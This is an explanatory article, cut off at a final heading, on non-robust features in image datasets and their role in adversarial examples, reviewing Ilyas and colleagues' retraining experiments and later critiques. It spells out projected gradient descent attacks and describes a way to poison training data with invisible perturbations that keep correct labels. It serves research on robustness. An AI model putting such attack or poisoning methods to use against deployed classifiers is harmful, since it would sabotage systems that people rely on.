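# Non-robust features in standard datasets and what they mean for training robust classifiers

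## What is a non-robust feature?

A non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps a classifier predict the correct label, but that a very small change to the input can erase or reverse. The term comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the standard image datasets contain many such patterns, most of them meaningless to people. Classifiers learn to rely on these patterns because they predict the label, and according to the paper, this is why tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool them.

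### Classifiers and the images that fool them

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so 3,072 numbers in all. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, then predicts the class with the highest score.

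Training sets the network's parameters, often millions of them. In standard training, the engineer picks a loss function that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, then adjusts the parameters in small steps until the average loss over the training images is low. Engineers often add randomly cropped or mirrored copies of the images, but standard training includes no adversary who searches for the small changes to an image that would raise the loss most. The usual measure of success is standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly.

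Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how little that measure reveals about nearby images. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see or invisible. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes do far less damage. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits still left about half correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none.

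### Budgets, attacks and accuracy under attack

To define a small change, researchers choose a norm to measure it and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses these to define adversarial examples. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, an adversarial example is any valid image z within distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class.

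Nearly all of the work measures changes with one of two norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for 32-by-32 images. This allows a change of a little over two brightness steps to each of the 3,072 values, or a change of half the range to a single value. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly, because moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.7.

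To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The ℓ∞ version works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
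2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back: wherever a value has moved further than ε from the original, return it to the edge of the allowed range. Then repeat from step 2.

Each PGD step computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where L is the loss, y the correct label and Π the projection. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, using seven PGD steps of size α = 2 and allowing each value to change by at most ε = 8 brightness levels. Starting from the original image, a value can reach the edge of its range in four steps, which leaves three for corrections. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

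Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack within a stated budget. The measured figure depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images (adversarial training), and it classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because a stronger attack may cause errors that the one used did not.

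Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to two weaknesses of plain PGD, its fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. To fix this, they built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size and use different losses. FAB also follows gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack uses only the classifier's outputs. For all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. It is now commonly used to measure robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public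 leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank more than 120 defended models.

A network with standard training loses almost all of its accuracy under adversarial perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network with 95.25% standard accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 4.49% under perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and to 0.0% with a budget of 0.5.

Most of the evidence on non-robust features comes from a few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 of them for training. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 finer classes. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* introduced SVHN, which has over 600,000 digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Restricted ImageNet groups some of those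 classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect, because robust training on all of ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*, Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images, with 500 training images per class. *MedMNIST v2* (2021) collects 12 two-dimensional and six three-dimensional biomedical image datasets, with all images shrunk to 28 pixels a side.

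### The formal definitions

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, labeled y = +1 (say, frog) and y = −1 (truck). A feature is any function f that turns an image into a real number. It could measure how furry the image looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that nobody could put into words. They shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and unit variance over the data. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

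The usefulness of a feature is E[y·f(x)], where E is the average over images and their labels. It is positive when the feature tends to be high for frogs and low for trucks. Because features are scaled, usefulness cannot exceed 1. If a feature f has negative usefulness, −f is useful.

Robust usefulness puts an attacker inside the average:

E[ inf y·f(x+δ) ], with the infimum over all allowed changes δ.

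The infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach. The attacker picks the change that pushes the feature furthest against the correct label for each image separately, and robust usefulness is the average of the resulting values. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero. It is non-robust if its usefulness is clearly above zero but its robust usefulness is below zero, so that an attacker within the budget can make it point to the wrong class on average.

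Under these definitions, whether a feature is non-robust depends on the data and the set of allowed changes, not on a trained network. A classifier combines a choice of features with a weight for each. It sums w·f(x) over the features, adds a constant, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the values in the last layer before the class scores. The standard loss falls whenever this weighted sum agrees better with the labels, whether or not the agreement would hold under attack. Standard training therefore does not favor fur over an invisible speckle that predicts the label equally well.

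### How the budget decides the label

For one family of features the robust usefulness has an exact formula. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considered linear features, f(x) = aᵀx / s, where a is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and s is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data. Dividing by s gives the feature unit variance. (The data have mean zero here.)

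Since f is linear, f(x+δ) = f(x) + aᵀδ/s. The attacker controls only the added term and wants y·aᵀδ as low as possible. The lowest value within the budget is −ε‖a‖∗, where ‖a‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights. It does not depend on y, because for every allowed δ the opposite change −δ is allowed too. Nor does it depend on the image, so it comes straight out of the average:

robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖∗/s.

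The dual norm depends on the attacker's norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual norm is ℓ1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is also ℓ2.

A linear feature with usefulness 0.3 and a ratio ‖a‖∗/s of 4 has robust usefulness 0.3 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.1 at ε = 0.05, so it is robust. At ε = 0.1 its robust usefulness is 0.3 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.1, so it is non-robust. Its robust usefulness reaches zero at ε = 0.3/4 = 0.075. Every useful linear feature has such a threshold, equal to its usefulness divided by its ratio. Non-linear features have no equally simple formula, but their robust usefulness can never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget only gives the attacker more options. A claim that a feature is non-robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a norm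 and a budget.

The ratio also helps indicate which features are brittle. Suppose a feature adds up n pixel values with equal weights. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the sum by εn. If the pixels brighten and darken together, as in a large patch of sky, the natural spread of the sum also grows in proportion to n, and the ratio stays the same. If they vary independently, the spread grows only with √n, so the ratio grows with √n as well. A sum over 3,072 independent values is then about 55 times as easy to disturb as a single value. Brittle features therefore combine many faint signals that hardly vary in the data. This is consistent with Goh's finding, when separating frogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, that the data's principal directions with fine, high-frequency detail were less robust under an ℓ2 attack. Those directions were also less useful. Goh also noted that mixing a robust useful feature with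 a brittle useless one can produce a feature that meets the formal definition, which suggests that the definition is too broad.

### What earlier accounts blamed

By 2019 there were several explanations of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described them as "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image, though random sampling would hardly ever hit it. Other researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the network had learned accidental patterns in its particular training images. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 results were already evidence against pure overfitting. They found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another with a different design, or one trained on entirely separate images, an effect called transfer. Networks that had each memorised different accidental patterns should not share so many mistakes.

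Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described more precisely how overfitting could produce adversarial examples. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary can tilt along directions in which the data barely vary, bringing it very close to the images without reducing accuracy. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a weak penalty on complicated solutions) let the boundary tilt and produced strong adversarial examples, while proper regularisation prevented the strongest ones.

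Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. With thousands of inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Their logistic regression, a linear classifier, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Under this kind of attack, with ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

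Tanay and Griffin objected that the output on ordinary images also grows with n. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, and the change needed to fool the classifier was no less visible than before. Goh's ratio would lead us to expect this, since neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image mostly vary together. Many deep networks are also only piecewise linear, and the linear account needs an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different pieces. Assuming local linearity is still a good way to generate attacks with little compute, but it looks incomplete as an explanation.

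A third group of explanations was based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also proved that if a model misclassifies a small fixed fraction of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n, however the errors are arranged. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended this kind of result to images with pixel values between 0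 and 1.

It is less clear how far such theorems apply to photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect on concrete datasets and concluded that it was not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues argued against the geometric account by pointing out that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, which a strict geometric barrier would rule out. Work on the account continues, for instance in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026).

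These accounts mostly treat adversarial examples as aberrations that occur where the classifier has learned nothing useful. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues claimed instead that the attacker changes real evidence. On their account, a small perturbation that makes a network classify a frog as a truck adds patterns that go with trucks in the data and would help to recognise trucks in new photographs. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks trained on similar data will tend to find the same predictive patterns. Patterns that truly predict a class should be enough to train a classifier on, and Ilyas and colleagues built altered training sets to test this. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist in standard datasets and that classifiers will stay vulnerable as long as training does nothing to discourage their use, but not that every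 adversarial example arises this way.

This claim raises two questions. The first is how general it is: whether it covers most adversarial examples or only some, whether it holds beyond the few datasets used to test it, and whether the brittleness lies in the data at all or in the way networks learn from them. The second is what it implies for training. If adversarial examples came from overfitting, better regularisation should remove them without reducing accuracy. If they come from patterns that do predict the label, a robust classifier has to give up some of the evidence that makes an ordinary one accurate, unless it can find other evidence to replace it.

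## How did Ilyas and colleagues look for non-robust features in image datasets?

The features in a photograph aren't labeled, so researchers can't remove the non-robust ones by hand. Ilyas and colleagues instead used trained networks to approximate the two kinds of features. They approximated the robust features with the last-layer values of an adversarially trained network, and the non-robust features with whatever a small attack on a standard network can change. They used these approximations to build altered versions of the CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet training sets, trained new classifiers on them in the standard way, and tested the classifiers on the original test images.

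The architecture, loss and training procedure were all ordinary, so if one of the new classifiers behaves unusually, the altered images must be the cause.

### Rebuilding images from a network's last layer

Ilyas and colleagues wanted a training set in which only the features used by a robust network predict the label. The usefulness E[y·f(x)], defined earlier, should keep its original value for every feature f that the robust network uses and drop to zero for every other feature. The procedure for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog is as follows.

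1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Write g(x) for the values that an image x produces in its last layer before the class scores.
2. Compute g(x) for the dog photograph.
3. Draw another training image at random, ignoring its class. Suppose it shows a ship.
4. Change the pixels of the ship image by gradient descent so that its last-layer values approach those of the dog, that is, minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂ over the new image xᵣ. On CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with pixel values clipped to the valid range after each step.
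5. Store the resulting image with the label "dog".

Repeating this for every training image gives the robustified set. Unlike an attack, the descent doesn't limit how far the image can move from the ship.

The starting image is chosen at random so that the features the robust network ignores carry no information about the label. The rebuilt image may well keep some of the ship's faint patterns, but ships also serve as starting images for dogs, frogs and trucks. This works only if the descent doesn't change those ignored features. Ilyas and colleagues state this as an assumption, but they could not enforce it because they had no access to features outside the network's last layer.

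They also built a control set the same way, but with a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. If the rebuilding process itself made classifiers robust, perhaps by smoothing away fine detail, classifiers trained on the control set would be robust too.

The table gives their results on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set, with robust accuracy at two ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
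|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, robustified set started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard training, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard training, control set started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

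At the smaller perturbation budget, standard training on the robustified set gave more than ten times the robust accuracy of standard training on the original images. The control classifier was slightly more accurate on unmodified images but had almost no robustness. So the robustness came from the features of the adversarially trained network, and a classifier could gain it without being adversarially trained itself.

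But the new classifier gained only part of the adversarially trained network's robustness. It had a little under 60% of that network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 and about 30% at ε = 0.5. To investigate the shortfall, Ilyas and colleagues measured the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 on three sets of images. It was 77.33% on the robustified training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on the ordinary test images. About half of that decline is the usual gap between training and test images, and the rest appears because rebuilt images differ from real photographs. Later researchers tested the robustified training set with other attacks and budgets and reported weaker results, which bears on whether non-robust features can be filtered out of data.

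Ilyas and colleagues tried to disprove their result by running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and an attack with a different loss for 1,000 steps, searching over step sizes for each. Accuracy levelled off at about 48%. Both attacks follow gradients, and AutoAttack did not exist yet.

Ilyas and colleagues also considered whether the rebuilt images might encode the weights of the network used to make them. If so, only a network with the same architecture should be able to learn from them. But they got the same results with different architectures, for both the robustified and the control set.

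Images in the control set tend to look like the starting image, so a person sees a ship with the label "dog". A classifier trained on thousands of such images still recognised 87.68% of real test photographs. Starting from noise worked much less well, possibly because the resulting images are too unlike photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, part of an exchange with other researchers in the online journal Distill, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) called the control set a perfect example of a model doing well without any information that people would find meaningful. But the descent that produced the control set could change the images without limit, and it did not separate robust features from non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues needed small changes to separate the two.

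### Relabelling slightly attacked images

The other construction uses an ordinary adversarial attack. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, then did the following for each training image x with true class y.

1. Choose a target class t.
2. Use PGD to find the image within distance ε of x for which the network's loss on class t is lowest. They used 100 steps of length 0.1. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, whose images are much larger.
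3. Store the attacked image with the label t.

Then they trained a new classifier from scratch on the stored images and labels and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

They chose the target class t in two ways. For the random-target set, they drew t at random from all the classes, separately for each image. For the shifted-target set, they used the class that follows the image's original class in the dataset's list, with the last class wrapping round to the first.

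For the random-target set, the randomly chosen label for the dog photograph might be "cat". PGD then adds a faint pattern that makes the standard network classify the image as a cat, and the image goes into the new training set labelled "cat". The target label for the next dog might be "truck", and about one dog in ten keeps its own label. For the shifted-target set, the target label for every dog is "frog", because "frog" follows "dog" in CIFAR-10's list of classes. Likewise, the target is "ship" for every horse and "aeroplane" for every truck. To a person, the images in both sets look almost exactly like the originals, so nearly all the labels look wrong.

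What a classifier should learn from this depends on how each kind of feature now correlates with the new label. A small made-up example with two classes, cat (+1) and dog (−1), shows the difference. Its robust feature, which Engstrom and colleagues used in their reply, equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can move it by at most 0.1. Its non-robust feature has usefulness 0.3, and an attack can move it by 1. In this example, the attack moves both features as far as it can towards the target class.

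| Average of (new label × feature) | Random-target set | Shifted-target set |
|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 |
| Non-robust feature | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | −0.3 + 1 = 0.7 |

With random targets, neither feature is correlated with the new label before the attack. The attack then creates a strong correlation for the non-robust feature and a weak one for the robust feature. With shifted targets, each feature initially indicates the wrong class, because every dog is now labeled "cat". The attack is strong enough to reverse the non-robust feature's correlation with the new label, but it barely changes the robust feature. In the shifted-target training set, the robust feature therefore has a strong negative correlation with the new label, while the non-robust feature has a positive one.

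The test photographs show which of these the classifier learned. They contain no attack, so a dog has the robust features of a dog and the non-robust features of a dog. If the classifier has learned that doggy shapes mean "frog", it will call the dog a frog and be wrong. To be right, it has to recognise the faint dog patterns that are already in the photograph, and it can only have met these as perturbations added to images of other things. (In CIFAR-10's shifted-target set, they were added to deer.)

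Ilyas and colleagues report these test accuracies on unmodified images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten equally large classes gives 10% accuracy, so the classifier learned a good deal about real photographs from both altered sets. This would not happen if the perturbations merely exploited quirks of the attacked network. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues describe such a case, in which a network puts a large weight on a feature that carries no information about natural images, and an attacker changes the prediction by slightly changing that feature. A new classifier trained on the altered images would learn to rely on the same useless feature and would do no better than chance on the test set.

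The Restricted ImageNet figures need more careful interpretation because its nine classes are very uneven in size. They are made from 203 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would score 58%, which makes 64.4% less impressive than it looks against a 10% baseline. However, training on the shifted-target set does not favor answering "dog" by default. If the shift follows the order in which the paper lists the classes, the dog images are labeled "cat", and a program that always answered "cat" would be right on only 2 or 3% of test images.

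Ilyas and colleagues also ran some risk of tuning the classifiers to the test set, because they chose training settings by grid search and a validation set drawn from the altered data does not show how well a classifier will do on real photographs. They therefore reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its highest point. They also tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. The random-target classifier scored 55% there and the shifted-target classifier 44%, both higher than expected from their CIFAR-10 scores and the usual relation between the two test sets.

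### Why the shifted-target result is the stronger evidence

The random-target classifier is more accurate, but its accuracy is harder to interpret. In the two-class example, the robust feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the new label, which is small but in the right direction. A network trained on 50,000 images may be able to use it, so some of the 63.3% accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations. Goh measured how much this leakage could contribute, which helps determine how much of the attack depends on non-robust features.

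Leakage of this kind cannot help in the shifted-target set. The attack can weaken the link between dog-like shapes and the label "frog", but by the definition of a robust feature it cannot reverse it. Anything the classifier learns from robust features will therefore lower its score on the test set, so the 43.7% must come from non-robust features, even after the robust ones have reduced the score. Engstrom and colleagues write that they designed the shifted-target set largely for this reason.

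The same argument addresses Goh's objection that the formal definition also covers mixtures of a robust useful feature and a brittle useless one. If the network relied only on such mixtures, the attack on the shifted-target set would flip the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a classifier trained on the set would fail on real photographs. It did not fail, so at least some of the brittle features must be predictive in themselves. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions can express.

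They also tested more directly which kind of feature a classifier relies on. They scored the classifier trained on the shifted-target set against shifted test labels, so that calling a dog a frog counted as correct. It scored 16.2% on these labels and 43.7% on the true ones. Relying on the robust features in the training set would lead a classifier to predict the shifted labels, while relying on the non-robust features would lead it to predict the true ones. This classifier had therefore relied mostly on non-robust features, although predictive robust features were available.

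Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the construction with an adversarially trained network instead of the standard one. A budget of 0.5 is usually too small to change that network's prediction, so PGD adds few non-robust features. The shifted-target classifier scored 5.8% against the true labels and 65.5% against the shifted ones. Without strong non-robust features in the images, the new classifier learned the shifted labels as a person would, for example by labeling dogs as frogs. The random-target version still reached 25.2%, well above chance, which fits the suspicion that random targets let some robust features through.

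Other researchers reproduced the basic effect. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the overview of the Distill exchange, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Goh replicated both the random-target and the shifted-target experiments under ℓ2 attacks. Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher at Harvard and OpenAI, replicated the shifted-target experiment under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Both were initially sceptical, and no replication attempt failed. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later obtained 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones.

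Networks' preference for non-robust features when both kinds are present seems to depend on the attack and perhaps on the network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on shifted-target images. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the classifier scored 33.2% against the true labels and 27.3% against the shifted ones. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it scored 23.7% against the true labels and 40.4% against the shifted ones. That 23.7% is still more than twice what guessing would give, and more than a classifier relying on robust features alone could get, so the network still learned from non-robust features.

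Nakkiran also noticed that the shifted-target result implies a way to sabotage training data. Suppose an attacker perturbs every dog towards "frog", the next class in the list, but keeps the correct label "dog", and does the same for the other classes. The classifier will learn to associate faint frog patterns with the label "dog". On real photographs, it will tend to call frogs dogs, and dogs deer. By symmetry with the original result, an attacker who changes each CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm could make the classifier give the previous class's label to 43.7% of test images. Every training label would still be correct, and no person would notice the changes to the images.

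### Do shared features explain transfer?

If adversarial examples transfer because different networks find the same predictive patterns, then an architecture that is better at learning the attacked network's non-robust features should be easier to fool with attacks made on that network.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the CIFAR-10 shifted-target set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures were VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and another ResNet-50. Each architecture's accuracy on unmodified test images shows how well it picks up the features the original ResNet-50 used. Separately, they trained each architecture on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured how often it was fooled by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

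Architectures that learned more from the shifted-target set were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. Test accuracies lay between 25% and 50%, and transfer rates between 60% and 100%. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stricter definition of transfer, under which the second network has to predict the attacker's chosen class and not just any wrong class. Transfer rates fell below 80%, but the relation was the same.

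Five architectures and one attacked network are too few to firmly establish a trend. One of the five points is also largely predictable, because two ResNet-50s are bound to resemble each other. The experiment fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out that architectures could resemble each other in some more general way that makes them both better at learning from each other's adversarial examples and easier to fool with them.

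Better evidence comes from attacks that do not transfer. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others, and found that a classifier trained on them learned almost nothing about real images. Engstrom and colleagues added this case to their plot and found that it fell on the same line as the other points. This supports the link between transfer and predictive features, but also shows that an attack can succeed without exploiting such features.

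### What the authors claimed

Ilyas and colleagues' central claim is that attackers can fool classifiers because classifiers respond to patterns that also predict the label in new images. They write in the abstract that their experiments establish the "widespread existence" of non-robust features in standard datasets, which is a strong claim for results on CIFAR-10 and nine groups of ImageNet classes. They also worked out a mathematical model of two Gaussian classes in which the effect can be calculated.

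Ilyas and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples result from a mismatch between the human idea of similarity and the patterns that predict labels, since only people regard the attacked dog and the original dog as the same picture. They inferred that as long as a classifier relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the classifier and meaningful to people. They argued that engineers will have to build human priorities into training to get robust and interpretable models.

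The title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggests a broader claim, and according to Nakkiran many readers took it literally. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability may also have other causes. In the Distill exchange, Engstrom and colleagues also listed two claims they had not meant to make.

Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can be bugs, produced by overfitting to a limited training set or by the geometry of high-dimensional space, and they welcomed Nakkiran's examples as a demonstration. But they argued that fixing such bugs will not be enough to make classifiers robust, because a classifier without bugs could still rely on non-robust features.

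The other was that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. A dataset may contain predictive non-robust features that a given network never learns, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn the ones that lead to adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues used the robustified set to defend a narrower position. People had blamed adversarial examples on parts of the usual training recipe, such as the optimiser, the ResNet design or the large number of parameters. The classifier trained on the robustified set had all of these and was still fairly robust on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so none of them can make a network vulnerable on every training set.

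## Do all adversarial examples exploit non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs. Their account explains less of the problem if such bugs are common, or if the retraining results don't come from non-robust features. Critics in the 2019 Distill exchange raised both possibilities. Other researchers have since developed a theory of why the retraining succeeds and measured how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs.

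### Robust features can leak into the perturbations

An attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may also make the picture very slightly more plane-like to a person. In Nakkiran's example, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack may tint the dog blue. The tint is too faint to matter in any single image. But in the random-target set, the rest of the picture carries no information about the new label, so a classifier trained on thousands of faintly blue images labelled "plane" could learn to associate blue with planes. Blueness is a robust feature that would also help it classify real photographs.

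*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a classifier can learn this way. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and kept its ten features, one weighted sum of pixel values per class. Because the features are linear, a change of ℓ2 size r can move the gap between two class scores by at most r times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. No such change can alter a prediction whose lead over every other class is larger than this limit. At r = 0.25, at least 80% of the classifier's test predictions met this condition, and each of the ten features also met a version of the formal definition of robustness.

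Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the random-target set, using only these ten features. It classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The same procedure with the shifted-target set gave 6.81%, worse than guessing.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but this looks like a slip. Ilyas and colleagues report 87.9% for random targets on Restricted ImageNet, but 63.3% on CIFAR-10, which Goh used. (The 44% that Goh gives for the shifted-target set is the CIFAR-10 figure.) With the correct total, leakage could account for a larger share of the accuracy above chance, about a quarter (13.5 of 53.3 percentage points).

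Goh points out that even that is a weak lower bound, because a deep network could pick up leaked features that a linear model misses. The random-target result is therefore poor evidence for how much non-robust features contribute. Engstrom and colleagues called leakage a valid concern but said the shifted-target set avoids it.

### Attacks that leave nothing to learn

The shifted-target result shows that ordinary PGD exploits predictive patterns at least some of the time. Nakkiran found that an attacker can avoid them by searching for a change that makes one network predict the target class while ten other networks, which differ from it only in their random starting weights, still predict the true class. Each step lowers the sum of the attacked network's loss on the target class and the other networks' average loss on the true class. A pattern that really predicts the target class should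 affect the other ten networks too, so the search ends up exploiting quirks of the attacked network.

The table compares this attack with plain PGD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the test accuracy of a classifier trained on a shifted-target set made with each attack, measured first against the true labels and then against the shifted labels.

| Attack | Success on attacked network | Success on a newly trained network | Retraining, true labels | Retraining, shifted labels |
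|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ (8/255) | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble-avoiding, ℓ∞ (8/255) | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 (2.5) | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble-avoiding, ℓ2 (2.5) | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ensemble-avoiding attack fooled the network it targeted about as often as PGD did, but it almost never fooled a new one. A classifier trained on its images learned to label dogs as frogs, as a person would if taught from the same images. These adversarial examples are bugs in the strict sense, because they fool the targeted network but contain nothing that helps to recognise the target class.

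The design of the attack exaggerates the contrast a little. Its second loss rewards changes that make the other networks favor the image's true class, which strengthens the link between dog features and the label "frog". Random targets avoid this problem because the true class then has no fixed relation to the new label. Crawford and colleagues built both versions. Retraining gave 11.3% with random targets, compared with 62.0% for plain PGD, and 7.8% with shifted targets, compared with 33.4%. So the perturbations seem to contain no useful features, as Nakkiran concluded.

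Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD added only a small amount of non-robust features, a classifier trained on the shifted-target set would still rely mostly on the robust ones. In the PGD rows, the ℓ∞ classifier relies mostly on robust features, but the ℓ2 classifier does not.

The choice of norm can't be the whole reason. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a WideResNet on a shifted-target set made with an ℓ∞ attack. The WideResNet scored 51.5% on the true labels, so it could have scored at most 48.5% on the shifted ones. The network or other details of the attack probably matter too.

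### A fragile network without brittle data

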